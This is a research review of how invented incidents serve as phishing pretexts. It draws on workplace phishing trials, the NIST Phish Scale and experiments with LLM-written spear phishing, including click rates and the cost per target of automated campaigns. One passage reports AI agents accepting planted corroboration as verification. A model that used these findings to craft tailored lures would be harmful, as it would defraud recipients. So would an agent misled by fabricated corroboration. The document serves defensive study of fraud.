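# AI-generated false events in phishing and fraud

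## What an invented incident does for a fraudster

Social engineering means deceiving someone into handing over money, access or information, rather than breaking into a system. Examples include a caller who poses as a bank's fraud team and persuades a customer to move her savings, and a stranger who bluffs his way past an office receptionist. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions under *social engineering*. The narrower ones cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the one from NIST's digital identity guidelines also covers fraud. The wider definition is more useful because a victim can lose a lot of money without giving up a password.

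Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to get someone to reveal a password, make a payment or install malicious software. The sender typically poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person (NIST's *phishing* entry), and the message may come by email, text or social media. Phishing tailored to one person or a small group is usually called spear phishing. A lure is a single phishing message, and its pretext is the story that explains why the message has arrived and why the recipient should act. *Digital Deception* (Schmitt and Flechais, 2023), a review of how generative AI might change these attacks, describes pretexting as fabricating a scenario to get information or access. In practice the scenario is often only partly fabricated. A fraudster can use the same fake login page with a story about an unpaid parcel fee, a job offer or a security breach, and the breach may be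 real.

### Real, invented and mistaken incidents

An exploited event is a real incident that fraudsters refer to in their messages. This tactic is old and widespread. In a sample of messages from 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2021, *Quantifying Psychological Sophistication of Malicious Emails* (2024) documents phishing emails that referred to floods and the pandemic, and scam emails that referred to earthquakes and wars.

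A false event is one that did not happen but that a fraudster presents as real. The standard example is a notice that an intruder has got into the recipient's account. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of a year of phishing traffic, lists such notices among the ordinary ways of creating urgency. Criminals also aim invented incidents at businesses. According to Daily Security Review's *Group-IB Exposes Five Brokers Fabricating Breach Alerts From Old Leaks*, the security company Group-IB identified five brokers in May 2026 who together posted 500 to 1,000 advertisements a month for corporate breaches that had not occurred. The brokers padded the advertisements with genuine data from old leaks at other companies. Banks in the Gulf region began full incident responses to these advertisements, involving lawyers and executives.

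An AI system can produce a false report of an incident without anyone intending to deceive, and people or other software may then repeat it. CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches*, an opinion article by two advisers at FTI Consulting, describes a company that had to answer a reporter's questions about a breach that a language model had made up. The article argues that criminals could then cite such a story in phishing messages. This is plausible, but the article records no such attack. In one, the mistaken report would serve the same purpose as an incident the fraudster had invented.

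The remedy depends on whether the incident is real, a fraudster's invention, or an AI system's mistake. After a real breach, a company can tell its customers what it will and will not send them. If a fraudster invented the breach, the company may not know that there is anything to deny. If an AI system made the mistake, part of the remedy lies with whoever runs the system.

### How the incident does its work

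Schmitt and Flechais reproduce a standard model of a social engineering attack, which runs from planning and information gathering through building a relationship with the target to exploiting that relationship. An invented incident is useful in the later phases, where it gives the recipient a reason for the contact, explains the hurry and excuses an odd request. The recipient may check the incident before acting.

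Contact from a stranger, or from a bank that is normally silent, needs a reason, and a real event puts one in the recipient's mind beforehand. In October 2006, for *Deceit and Deception*, Tsow and Jakobsson had 398 students rate screenshots of emails and web pages on a five-point scale from "certainly phishing" to "certainly not phishing". One email was a fake based on Dell's genuine recall of laptop batteries, at a time when the press was widely reporting laptop fires. It averaged 3.61, statistically level with the two best-rated emails, both genuine, even though its greeting was generic and its link led to an address Dell did not use. Tsow and Jakobsson attributed this to what they call narrative strength, meaning how well the text connects with the reader, and thought that without the news coverage the message might have bordered on the implausible.

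Their study also contains a rough opposite case, a genuine notice about the settlement of a lawsuit against Netflix that had drawn little attention. It averaged 2.72, lower than every other genuine email. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of news coverage, because the Netflix notice was also very long, had no logo or greeting, and carried dates that the researchers had altered. The students were also looking at pictures and hunting for fakes, which is not how people normally read email.

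An invented event lacks the support that news coverage and other people's experience give a real one. How much this weakens the fraud depends on who would be expected to know about the event. A flood that nobody else has noticed is hard to make convincing, but the recipient would not expect to find an intrusion into one person's account, or the arrest of one person's grandson, in the news. For such private incidents, an invented event can replace a real one with little loss of credibility. The fraudster can also choose the moment and fit the incident to the person, whereas someone exploiting a real event must wait for it to happen and then find people it affects.

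An invented incident also lets a fraudster create urgency, which takes almost no extra effort because the deadline is usually made up even when the event is real. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), emails with urgency cues scored 0.695 on a susceptibility measure from 0 to 1, against 0.529 for emails without them, the largest difference among the email characteristics studied. Urgent emails may differ in other ways too, so urgency may not explain the whole gap. Alarm can also reduce trust. Tsow and Jakobsson showed some students a credit union's real login page, which carried a large warning about an ongoing phishing attack, and showed others a calmer version. The students trusted the calmer version significantly more.

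The request itself is often unusual, such as a payment to a new account, a login at an unfamiliar address or a call that the recipient must keep secret. An incident makes it look reasonable. Dell ran its genuine recall from a web address separate from its main site, so an unfamiliar address was part of the true story, and the students marked down neither the real page nor the fake email for it. An invented incident may justify a request better than a real one. The Dell recall could justify a form about batteries but would have been a strange reason to ask for a bank password. A fraudster who invents the incident can start from the request and make up a story that calls for it, and there are no official instructions to contradict him.

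Some recipients check a message by looking up the event it mentions. If the event is real, the search succeeds, which may feel like confirmation but tells the recipient nothing about who sent the message. If the event is false and would have been public, the search finds nothing, which is the main weakness of invented disasters and breaches. A fraudster can try to fix this by planting corroboration, such as a news report, photograph or search result that appears independent. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, points out that several publishers repeating one assertion still amount to one piece of evidence. The experiments there tested AI agents running on a small language model, not people. The agents treated an unsupported claim as verified in 78.3% of cases when several publishers repeated the same material, and in 75.0% when one publisher issued it all.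 The extra publishers made no demonstrable difference, as the agents were already far too ready to believe a single one. People may behave differently.

The other way to check is to contact the supposed sender through a number or address the recipient already had. This exposes the fraud whether the event is real or false. Much of the hurry and secrecy in these frauds seems meant to prevent this check.

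### From messages to money

The result of a mass phishing campaign is a product of four quantities:

**victims = messages sent × share delivered × share who click × share who then comply**

"Comply" means doing what the fraudster wants after the click, such as entering a password or card number or approving a payment. In an invented example, a fraudster sends 200,000 messages and spam filters let half through. If 6% of the 100,000 recipients follow the link, 6,000 people reach the fake page, and if 5% of them comply, there are 300 victims. A better story might double the share who click to 12%. If the extra 6,000 people comply at the same rate, the number of victims doubles to 600. If they clicked mostly out of curiosity and only 1% of them comply, they add 60 victims, which raises the total by a fifth, to 360.

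In real campaigns, clicks can far outnumber stolen cards. A criminal network that sent scam texts with rented software drew 13 million clicks over seven months in 2023 and 2024, and 884,000 people entered card details, or about one for every fifteen clicks, according to heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*. In the New Zealand part of the operation, interest.co.nz reported over 59,000 clicks and 10,755 valid cards, a far higher share, but only 1,410 of those cards came with the authentication codes that let a thief load a card into a phone's digital wallet. Click counts alone would have been misleading in both cases.

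Oest and colleagues worked with a large financial company that could recognise its own customers when they landed on fake versions of its site. At least 7.42% of the recognised customers later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The largest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. The researchers attributed the success of the biggest attacks largely to evasion. The pages hid from security scanners, moved to new addresses and in some cases stayed up for months. The study did not measure the quality of the stories, but a story mainly affects the shares of people who click and comply, and even the best one fails if the message never arrives or the browser has already blocked the page.

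A pretext that persuades a few people to send their savings can do more damage than one that gets thousands to click. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing in 2025, more than for any other type of crime. Yet phishing is not on IC3's list of the ten costliest types, the tenth of which was card and cheque fraud at $282 million. Phishing losses must therefore have averaged less than about $1,500 a complaint, while the average across all complaints was $20,699. Investment fraud brought 72,984 complaints, by the count in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), and $8.6 billion in losses, or roughly $118,000 each. Some of the gap probably comes from how complaints are classified, since a fraud that starts with a phishing message and ends in a diverted company payment may be recorded under payment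 diversion instead of phishing.

### Four claims

How much invented incidents matter comes down to four claims, each of which could turn out false while the others hold.

First, **a story that fits the recipient gets more responses**. Researchers who run workplace phishing trials use the term "premise alignment" for how well the pretext suits the recipient's work, expectations and recent experience. The Dell email suggests that this fit matters, but Williams and Polage (2018), in *How persuasive is phishing email?*, give some reason for doubt. They had people judge 20 emails, some of which mentioned the Rio Olympics, and reported significant effects for authentic-looking design and the type of persuasion used, but did not list the Olympic reference among them. Mentioning a current event may have little effect unless it also gives the reader something to do.

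The second claim is that **real events are followed by more fraud**. A rise in disaster-themed emails after a disaster doesn't establish this, because fraudsters might be sending additional messages or just putting a new story on messages they would have sent anyway.

If real events help fraudsters, news coverage and shared experience could be the reason, and invented events have neither. Showing that invented events help too therefore takes separate evidence. The steps above suggest that they can when the incident is private, but that they are less likely to when people would expect it to be public.

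The last claim is that **AI makes it easier to invent and corroborate incidents**. Schmitt and Flechais expect generative AI to help with realistic content, targeting and automation, and Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, argue that language models allow highly personalised social engineering on a large scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the FBI's first figures for AI-enabled fraud as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in 2025, about 4% of all reported losses. The figures do not separate out frauds that rest on an invented incident, and they depend on victims noticing that AI was involved. Inventing an incident also took little effort before AI. *Quantifying Psychological Sophistication of Malicious Emails* includes four real messages so alike that they seem to come from one template. If AI does save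 fraudsters effort, the saving is more likely to come from fitting a story to each recipient and manufacturing the supporting evidence that a suspicious one would look for.

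## Workplace phishing trials: how much the story matters

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails to train them, and count how many people click. These exercises are also the best evidence on whether a well-chosen story gets more responses, because recipients are reading their real inboxes at work and don't know which message is the test. Within one organisation, the click rate can be under 2% for one message and over 30% for another. Training changes click rates far less than that, and several research groups have tried to work out what explains the gap between messages.

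### The NIST exercises

NIST ran fifteen phishing exercises between 2012 and 2016 on one of its own units, about 70 people whose jobs included finance, workplace safety and administration. The unit's security officer chose messages modelled on attacks then in circulation, and staff knew that tests would come but not when. In *User Context*, Greene, Steves and colleagues report click rates from 1.6% to 49.3% for the first twelve exercises, averaging 17.3%. The rate stayed erratic across different stories, but when the officer sent the same package-delivery notice three times, it fell from 28.6% to 12.2% and then to 7.7%, so staff may have learned to recognise that message.

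The message with the highest rate imitated a real attack on NIST from shortly before. It appeared to come from the director's personal email account and concerned a new safety requirement, and workplace safety was part of the unit's job. Almost as many people, 43.8%, clicked on an automated notice of an invented violation of the internet policy. A message about Ebola, which the officer sent during the 2014 outbreak, had the lowest rate. The subject was in the news and the unit dealt with health matters, but NIST's spam filter had put the message in people's junk folders, where one person found it and opened the attachment.

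Click rates alone could not explain this spread, so the researchers surveyed the recipients in three 2016 exercises. The messages were a voicemail notification (11.6% clicked), an unpaid invoice (20.5%) and an order confirmation (9.1%). The respondents were 22 people who had clicked and 58 who had not.

Both groups were conscientious, but those who clicked were afraid of failing to act, while those who didn't were afraid of installing malicious software. One person who clicked thought the voicemail might be from a supervisor, and several thought they had missed a payment on a contract. The clickers also tended to trust NIST's filters to stop anything dangerous, whereas the others expected some attacks to get through.

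The invoice message succeeded partly because of recent events in the office. About a third of the unit had duties that closely matched the story, and a genuine unpaid bill had recently caused trouble there. One person had spoken the day before to a new colleague in accounts payable and assumed the email was from that colleague. People who had nothing to do with invoices wondered why they had received one, then noticed that the attachment was the wrong type or that the sender wasn't in the staff directory. Some people who did handle invoices also caught it, one because the invoice number didn't fit the series used on their projects.

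Greene and colleagues concluded that people interpret the details of a message in the light of their own work. If the story fits, they notice reassuring details, such as an internal email address, and stop looking, but if it doesn't, they start checking. The idea of premise alignment comes from this conclusion, which implies that a good story gives the recipient of a fraudulent message a reason to click and also makes them less likely to look for mistakes.

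The evidence that premise alignment affects click rates is suggestive but thin. Twenty-two people explained their own mistakes after learning that they had been caught, and one researcher sorted the answers into themes. Greene and colleagues used premise alignment to explain click rates from earlier years, which they already knew. The unit's duties were so varied that almost any message would suit somebody, so the explanation is hard to refute after the fact. A better test is to rate the messages before sending them and see whether the ratings predict who clicks.

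### Scoring a message

*A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) proposed a rating for phishing emails that combines a count of visible cues with a judgement of premise alignment. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the current rules.

The cues are observable features that might give a message away. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a link that hides its true address, a missing signature, threatening language and a sense of urgency. The rater counts every instance. A total of 1 to 8 is "few", 9 to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many". Fewer cues make a message harder to detect.

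For premise alignment, the rater gives each of five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

- how closely the message imitates a workplace process
- how relevant it is to the recipients' work
- how well it matches other events, inside or outside the workplace
- how much concern it creates about the consequences of *not* clicking
- how far training or specific warnings have prepared the recipients for it

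**premise alignment = process + relevance + events + consequences − preparation**

The result can lie anywhere between −8 and 32. A score of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The rater then looks up the difficulty of detecting the message:

| Cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
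| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Steves and her co-authors counted 14 cues in NIST's invented web violation message, which counts as "some", and judged its alignment to be high under an earlier version of the rules that had no points. As an illustration, a rater using the current rules might give it 6 for process, because NIST does scan its logs, 6 for relevance, because the conduct policy covers everyone, 0 for outside events, 8 for consequences, because a violation can lead to dismissal, and 2 for preparation, which is subtracted. The total is 6 + 6 + 0 + 8 − 2 = 18, which is strong alignment, so the message rates as very difficult to detect. That is consistent with the 43.8% who clicked.

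It only just agrees, though. A rater who gave 4 for preparation would get a total of 16, which is medium, and the message would drop to moderately difficult. One more cue would have the same effect. Steves and colleagues chose the boundaries between "few", "some" and "many" while looking at the click rates, so the good match between ratings and clicks in their seven exercises is partly a result of that choice.

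On this scale, a reference to a real event can earn points under "events", while an invented incident may earn none there but can earn full points under "consequences". The guide's examples of a high score for consequences include a possible leak of health information and ransomware. But threats and urgency also count as cues, which make a message easier to detect. An alarming sentence therefore pushes the rating in both directions, and the scale does not show whether alarm helps a fraudster on balance.

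A second invented incident at NIST had a much lower click rate than the web violation. Steves and colleagues describe a message telling 5,024 staff about a security breach affecting the small devices that generate login codes, and only 8.7% clicked. About 43% of staff had no such device, but even if everyone who clicked had one, the rate among people with devices would have been only about 15%. The message led to a fake login page, where 107 of the 439 people who clicked entered their details, or 2.1% of all recipients. The web violation message personally accused people in a small unit, while the breach message announced a product fault to the whole agency, and many staff would have expected NIST to handle any replacement.

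### Does the scale predict clicks?

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the scale on a much larger group. Security staff at an American financial technology company sorted ready-made lures into easy, medium and hard, and each of 12,511 employees received one. The click rate was 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard. Training had no detectable effect, as 10.5% of trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8% of a small untrained group.

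Rozema and Davis present this as the first large-scale validation of the Phish Scale. The doubling from easy to hard is real, but their list of 18 lures, which gives each one's number of cues and an alignment score from 1 to 3, makes it doubtful that the scale's ratings explain it. A lure with an Excel attachment and one with a Word attachment have identical scores, yet the first counts as easy and the second as hard. On average, the hard lures have slightly *lower* alignment than the easy ones (2.1 against 2.4) and slightly more cues.

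By NIST's table, only two of the 18 messages would be very difficult to detect, one about an undelivered email and one with a request from the marketing department. The company's staff put both in the easy group. The only two that would be least difficult to detect, both titled "Vulnerabilities", are in the hard group.

The trial therefore shows that some lures get twice as many clicks as others, and perhaps that experienced security staff can predict which ones. It is weak evidence that premise alignment in particular makes the difference. The difficulty group explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, although that figure is bound to be small when nine in ten people don't click on anything. Rozema and Davis wonder whether the scale will stay useful now that language models can write phishing messages without the usual mistakes.

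### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most informative comparison of stories comes from a trial designed to study training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses eight monthly rounds of test emails in 2023, covering 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation had randomly divided the employees into five groups. Four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked on a test link. The page was either static or interactive, and either generic or based on the email they had just clicked. The fifth group saw only an error page.

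A second randomization determined which lure each person received in which month, so the ten lures went to broadly similar groups. Differences in the failure rate (the share who clicked) are therefore some evidence of how the messages themselves affected clicking.

| Lure | Story | Recipients | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | Account suspended after suspicious activity | 4,931 | 1.82% |
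| Login account | Hackers have stolen the recipient's password | 12,720 | 1.85% |
| Open enrolment | Enrolment for staff benefits is approaching | 14,691 | 7.62% |
| Shared document | Someone has shared a file | 15,683 | 8.99% |
| Medical document | A doctor has shared a file for urgent review | 18,438 | 9.20% |
| DocuSign | Documents are waiting for review | 23,526 | 9.63% |
| Building evacuation | Staff must acknowledge a new evacuation plan | 17,359 | 10.33% |
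| Traffic ticket | The recipient has a speeding fine, which will increase | 17,676 | 18.60% |
| Dress code | New rules, with discipline for violations | 4,954 | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | New rules on vacation and sick leave | 17,923 | 30.80% |

All of these stories were invented, including the hospital's new vacation policy, but only three describe something bad that has already happened to the recipient: the suspended account, the stolen password and the speeding ticket. The unweighted average for those three is 7.4%, against 14.9% for the seven stories about ordinary office business. The account alarms, the type of invented incident most familiar from real phishing, had the lowest rates.

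Ho and colleagues did not test why the vacation notice worked better than the password reset. Staff have probably seen many account alarms, real and fake, and phishing warnings often use them as examples. A demand to reset a password may also be suspicious in itself. A notice about vacation rules doesn't need to alarm employees to get them to open it, because the rules affect all of them and sometimes change.

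The traffic ticket message had ten times the failure rate of the stolen password message, so invented incidents clearly differ in how well they deceive people. The Phish Scale doesn't easily explain the ticket's high rate. Speeding has little to do with hospital work, so a rater would probably score the message low on process and relevance and high only on consequences. But a speeding ticket is a private incident that could have happened to anyone who drives, so the message should be nearly as convincing when the ticket is invented. The high rate fits that expectation, although one message can't establish it.

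Comparisons between categories are also unreliable because the trial had only ten lures. The rate for each message is precise because so many employees took part, but three messages are too few to be a representative sample of invented incidents. The open enrolment and vacation messages both appeared to come from human resources and concerned benefits, yet their rates differ by a factor of four. A different choice of three incidents and seven routine notices could have reversed the averages.

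### Story against training

Across all ten lures, employees in the four training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. In an organisation with 10,000 staff, that is 170 fewer clicks for a typical message. The choice of story matters far more. At the rates in the table, the stolen-password message would get 185 clicks, the traffic ticket 1,860 and the vacation policy 3,080. Switching from the stolen password to the traffic ticket adds about ten times as many clicks as training prevents, and switching to the vacation policy adds seventeen times as many.

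Results for individual lures varied widely around the average. On the stolen-password lure, 3.44% of the control group failed, against roughly 1.1% of the training groups, so training appears to have cut clicks by about two thirds. On the vacation-policy lure, training made practically no difference: 31.02% of the control group failed, against an average of 30.75% in the training groups. These results don't show that training protects people against alarming stories but not dull ones, because the suspended-account lure raises almost the same alarm as the stolen-password lure, and there the control group did slightly better than most of the training groups.

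Training did so little partly because few employees paid attention to it. They spent under a minute on the training page in more than three quarters of sessions and formally completed the material in only 24%. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received interactive training without completing it, though this may reflect the kind of person who finishes such exercises. For static pages, each additional completed session was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failure, which may be because people who click often have more chances to complete training.

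Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course and how likely they were to click.

Employees who avoided one lure often clicked on a later one. 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. A fraudster who can keep trying different stories doesn't need to know in advance which one will work on a particular person.

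### Two studies of students

In a 2017 field experiment, *Got Phished?*, Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent fictitious emails to 7,225 undergraduates. Some messages offered a gain, such as a gift card, and others threatened the loss of something valuable, such as a course registration. Students were more likely to fall for messages that played on what they hoped to gain or feared losing. Invented problems can therefore work, even though the account alarms in San Diego did badly. Course registration matters to almost every student and the university can take it away, so a threat to it is both alarming and closely suited to its audience.

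*Phishing in an Academic Community* (Diaz, Sherman and Joshi, 2018) reports a smaller study at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Diaz and colleagues sent three messages, each to a separate random group of 450 students. One billed students for an online order they had never placed, and 45% clicked. Another congratulated students on winning a $100 gift card in a prize draw connected with the university's spring festival that Friday, and 349 of the 450 (78%) clicked. The researchers had deliberately included errors, among them a misspelt headline act and the initials of a different university.

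The festival message combined a real event with an invented prize, and the study did not test either one alone. The real event probably helped by explaining why a prize might exist and why the email had come that week. But the gift card was also a strong attraction in itself, and the other two messages offered nothing similar.

The last of the three messages used the confusion that the festival message had caused. It appeared to come from the university's IT department, referred to the recent phishing attack and told students to verify their identity within 48 hours or lose their accounts. The attack was an exploited event, because fake emails really had gone round the campus. Although the student events board, the IT department and the campus police had all put out alerts about those emails, 42% clicked.

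That was the lowest of the three rates, and the alerts may have made students more careful. They may also have made the new message more believable by confirming that there had been an attack. The experiment can't separate the two effects, since nobody received the same message without the preceding scare. Clicking also varied by major. Among students who opened the email, 22% of engineering and IT majors clicked, compared with 68% of those in arts, humanities and social sciences.

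### Testing invention directly

The trials give good support to the claim that some stories get many more clicks than others, and moderate support to the claim that fit is one reason. They provide much less evidence on whether inventing an incident helps a fraudster. To test that, researchers would send the same message in three versions, mentioning a real incident, an invented one of the same kind and seriousness, or none, while keeping the sender, length, link, request and timing the same. None of these trials did this. The San Diego vacation and stolen-password messages, for instance, differ in the supposed sender, the action requested, the presence of a threat and how often staff have seen something similar, and any of these could explain part of the gap in clicks.

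The organisations also made sure that their messages arrived. UC San Diego Health configured its email system to let the test lures through. Twice, wrong settings led Microsoft's filter to quarantine nearly all the messages to one control cohort. The researchers excluded these cohorts, which was sensible for a study of training, but the failure rates therefore describe only people whom a lure has already reached. If a filter stopped 95% of the vacation messages sent to 10,000 people, 500 would arrive and about 154 people would click. That is fewer than the 185 who would click on the stolen-password message if all 10,000 copies got through. A real fraudster's emails might evade filters better than test emails from a well-known commercial library.

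Another difficulty is that most of the trials counted only clicks. People who open a notice about vacation rules might be as reluctant to enter a password as most of those who clicked in the NIST breach exercise. Stories about an alarming incident could lose fewer or more people at the password stage, and the San Diego data aren't enough to tell which.

The trials also leave out many of the invented incidents that matter most in real fraud. The company in Rozema and Davis's study excluded distressing stories, such as family emergencies, to protect its employees. The lures in such trials are therefore milder than those some criminals use. If extreme alarm makes people much more compliant, workplace trials will tend to underestimate how much an invented incident helps a fraudster.

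A test at the University of California, Santa Cruz shows why organisations avoid such stories. In August 2024 the university sent a phishing test disguised as an emergency notice about a fictitious Ebola case on campus. It apologised, acknowledging that the message had caused unnecessary panic and could damage trust in public health announcements. NIST's 2014 test also used Ebola, but during a real epidemic and in a message that almost nobody saw.

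A test like this can do harm even if nobody clicks. Someone who believes the subject line and calls her family has already been harmed, yet she counts as a success if she doesn't follow the link. People may also hesitate over the next genuine warning. In Maryland, even a gift card email caused confusion. Diaz and colleagues had told the IT department about their study in advance, but not all of its staff knew, and the researchers afterwards thought that they should have told the events board too.

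A researcher could avoid some of the harm by inventing a minor private incident, such as a small billing error, comparing it with a genuine one of the same size, and telling everyone the truth soon afterwards. That would be a fair test of whether invention itself makes a story less persuasive. It would not show how people respond to a false report of an outbreak or an injured child, and warning participants beforehand would remove the surprise on which those frauds rely.

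## Trials of phishing messages written by AI

In the workplace trials, everyone who received a given lure received the same text, so the story suited some people and not others. A language model can write a different message for each recipient, which might help a fraudster in three ways. The prose might be better, without the mistakes that reveal a fake. The model might research each target and use what it finds to improve premise alignment. Or the messages might persuade no more people than before but cost much less to produce. Trials since 2023 offer little evidence of a gain from better prose, reasonable evidence of a gain from research, and strong evidence of lower costs.

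### The 2024 spear phishing trial

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could handle every step from researching a person to sending the email. They recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering a $5 gift card. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field and expected targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. The researchers randomly split the volunteers into four groups of about 25.

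| Group | Message | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | A reworded spam email that mentioned a seminar | 12% |
| Human expert | One invitation to join research projects, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, based on a web search about them | 54% |
| AI with human editing | The same, with researchers correcting the profile or text | 56% |

The AI's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The editors changed the text of about half the emails they checked, usually by a word or two, and these changes made no clear difference to the click rate.

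When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, it took an average of 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. Correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds per message. The AI alone needed no human time and cost about four cents an email.

The human expert wrote one email for the whole group, while the AI researched each person, so the two 54% results don't prove that AI had caught up with human experts. The expert's well-chosen bulk message did as well as the AI's individually tailored ones, at least among participants who were nearly all students or researchers.

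A fault in the expert emails weakens the comparison further. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports that a formatting error altered the links in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who got those emails clicked. Working back from the percentages, that is 8 of 11, which leaves 5 of the other 13, or 38%. Without the error, the expert might have done worse than the AI, but the groups are too small to rank the two. Even for the whole AI group, 14 clicks from 26 people are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%.

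### Better prose

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested the writing more directly in a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent test emails to 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Staff received either a generic or a personalised message, written by either a person or an AI.

The AI's generic message had a click rate of 3.7%, compared with 4.1% for the human one. The AI's writing gave no visible advantage. However, one message was about a staff survey and the other about a password reset, so a weaker story in the AI's message could have hidden a benefit from its writing.

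Other trials of generic messages had similar results. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails among roughly 9,000 employees of a large American public university. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, the AI-written emails performed as well as the human-written ones. They also describe a trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 participants, in which AI-written messages outperformed traditional ones in some cases. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, GPT-4 emails reached click rates of up to 44%, while emails people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%.

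This fits the evidence from San Diego, where changing the story affected the click rate far more than anything else. But the researchers who wrote the human messages in these comparisons write well in their recipients' language. A fraudster who writes the victim's language badly might gain a lot from a model's prose, and none of these trials tested that.

### Research on the target

For the personalised emails at Braunschweig, the AI started with only an email address for each person. Czybik and colleagues found public information on 4,010 staff members, and small open models running on the team's own hardware turned it into a profile and an email for 3,310 of them. Of those 3,310 people, 10.0% clicked. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute behind the trial, describes the AI emails as three times as effective as generic ones.

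The real gain from personalisation is probably smaller, because most people who got a generic message had no public information online and were less likely to click anyway. Of these people, 3.2% clicked on the AI's generic email. The researchers also sent generic messages to about 600 people who did have public information, and the breakdown of results implies that about 7% of them clicked on the AI's version and 5% on the human one. Among comparable people, personalising the email therefore multiplied clicks by between 1.5 and 2.

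A senior researcher with the same information did much better, spending seven minutes on each of 100 targets and getting clicks from 24 of the 99 people who received the emails. Czybik and colleagues take this as a sign of what stronger models might achieve. They chose local models partly for privacy, and in a small side test ChatGPT produced better profiles. Their models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results probably understate what current models could do.

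Personalised messages based on more information about the recipient did not get more clicks. The click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium ones and 6.3% for those with the longest. The last group clicked on the generic messages at rates of 5.3% and 5.6%, so personalisation made little difference for them. When the researchers compared the profiles with the emails, they found that the models had paraphrased the long profiles more loosely and dropped specific details.

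*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested how personal details affect responses to phishing emails. In the study, 180 working Americans supplied facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote each of them eight phishing emails at four levels of detail. The first level used only the person's workplace, the second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Convincingness rose by only 2.4 points per level on a 100-point scale.

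Participants' explanations showed why more detail was not always better. Details that matched their role and routine made an email believable, while a wrong or vague detail, or a request through a channel their workplace didn't use, raised suspicion. These explanations support the idea of premise alignment better than the click rates do, because they show that the same kind of information can make an email more or less believable depending on how well it fits. But the participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and they only said what they would do. They had also supplied accurate facts, which a fraudster would have to find.

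The Braunschweig trial tested real behaviour, but its conditions differed from those of a real attack. Staff had received a warning and training material a week before the emails began, which probably lowered the click rate. The university had also told its spam filter to let the messages through, which could have raised the number of clicks. This effect may have been small, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages when the researchers tested it on them.

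None of the trials had a group that received an invented incident written by AI. The personalised emails mostly offered opportunities, such as conference invitations and research collaborations. They show that a model can find out what someone works on and invent a plausible offer. They don't show whether it can choose a misfortune that the same person would believe. Facts from a staff page, such as a chemist's research topic, may be little use for inventing a story about her bank account.

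### Cost per target

Even if AI made messages no more persuasive, cheaper tailoring would change whom it pays to attack. The expected gain from one target is:

**expected gain = sum taken × share who click × share of clicks that lead to a payment − cost of the attempt**

In Heiding's trial, the click rate was 54% whether the work was done by hand or by AI. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which is the median rate at which clicks turn into sales in legitimate marketing. At these rates, any one target would have a 1.27% chance of paying.

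Researching and writing a phishing email by hand takes 34 minutes, which costs about $1.28 at $2.25 an hour, the researchers' figure for the average wage worldwide. An automated email costs about 5 cents, including a cent for the web address that sends it. At a success rate of 1.27%, a fraudster must take about $100 from each victim to break even by hand, and about $4 with AI.

If a target could lose $50, the attacker's expected takings are 63 cents, so an attempt loses about 65 cents by hand and gains 58 cents with AI. The AI message is no better, but its lower cost makes this person profitable to attack.

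The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. At Braunschweig's 10% click rate, they would be about $540 and $21. Whatever the click rate, though, the fraudster needs about 25 times as much from each victim to justify working by hand.

Most fraudsters could send a bulk message for almost nothing, so tailoring with AI is worthwhile only if it brings in more than the few cents it adds. At Braunschweig, it raised clicks by about four percentage points among comparable people. If 2.35% of those who click go on to pay, and a successful attack brings in the $136 that Heiding and colleagues assume, the extra clicks are worth about 13 cents per target. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a personalised email at less than 3 cents, so tailoring would be profitable.

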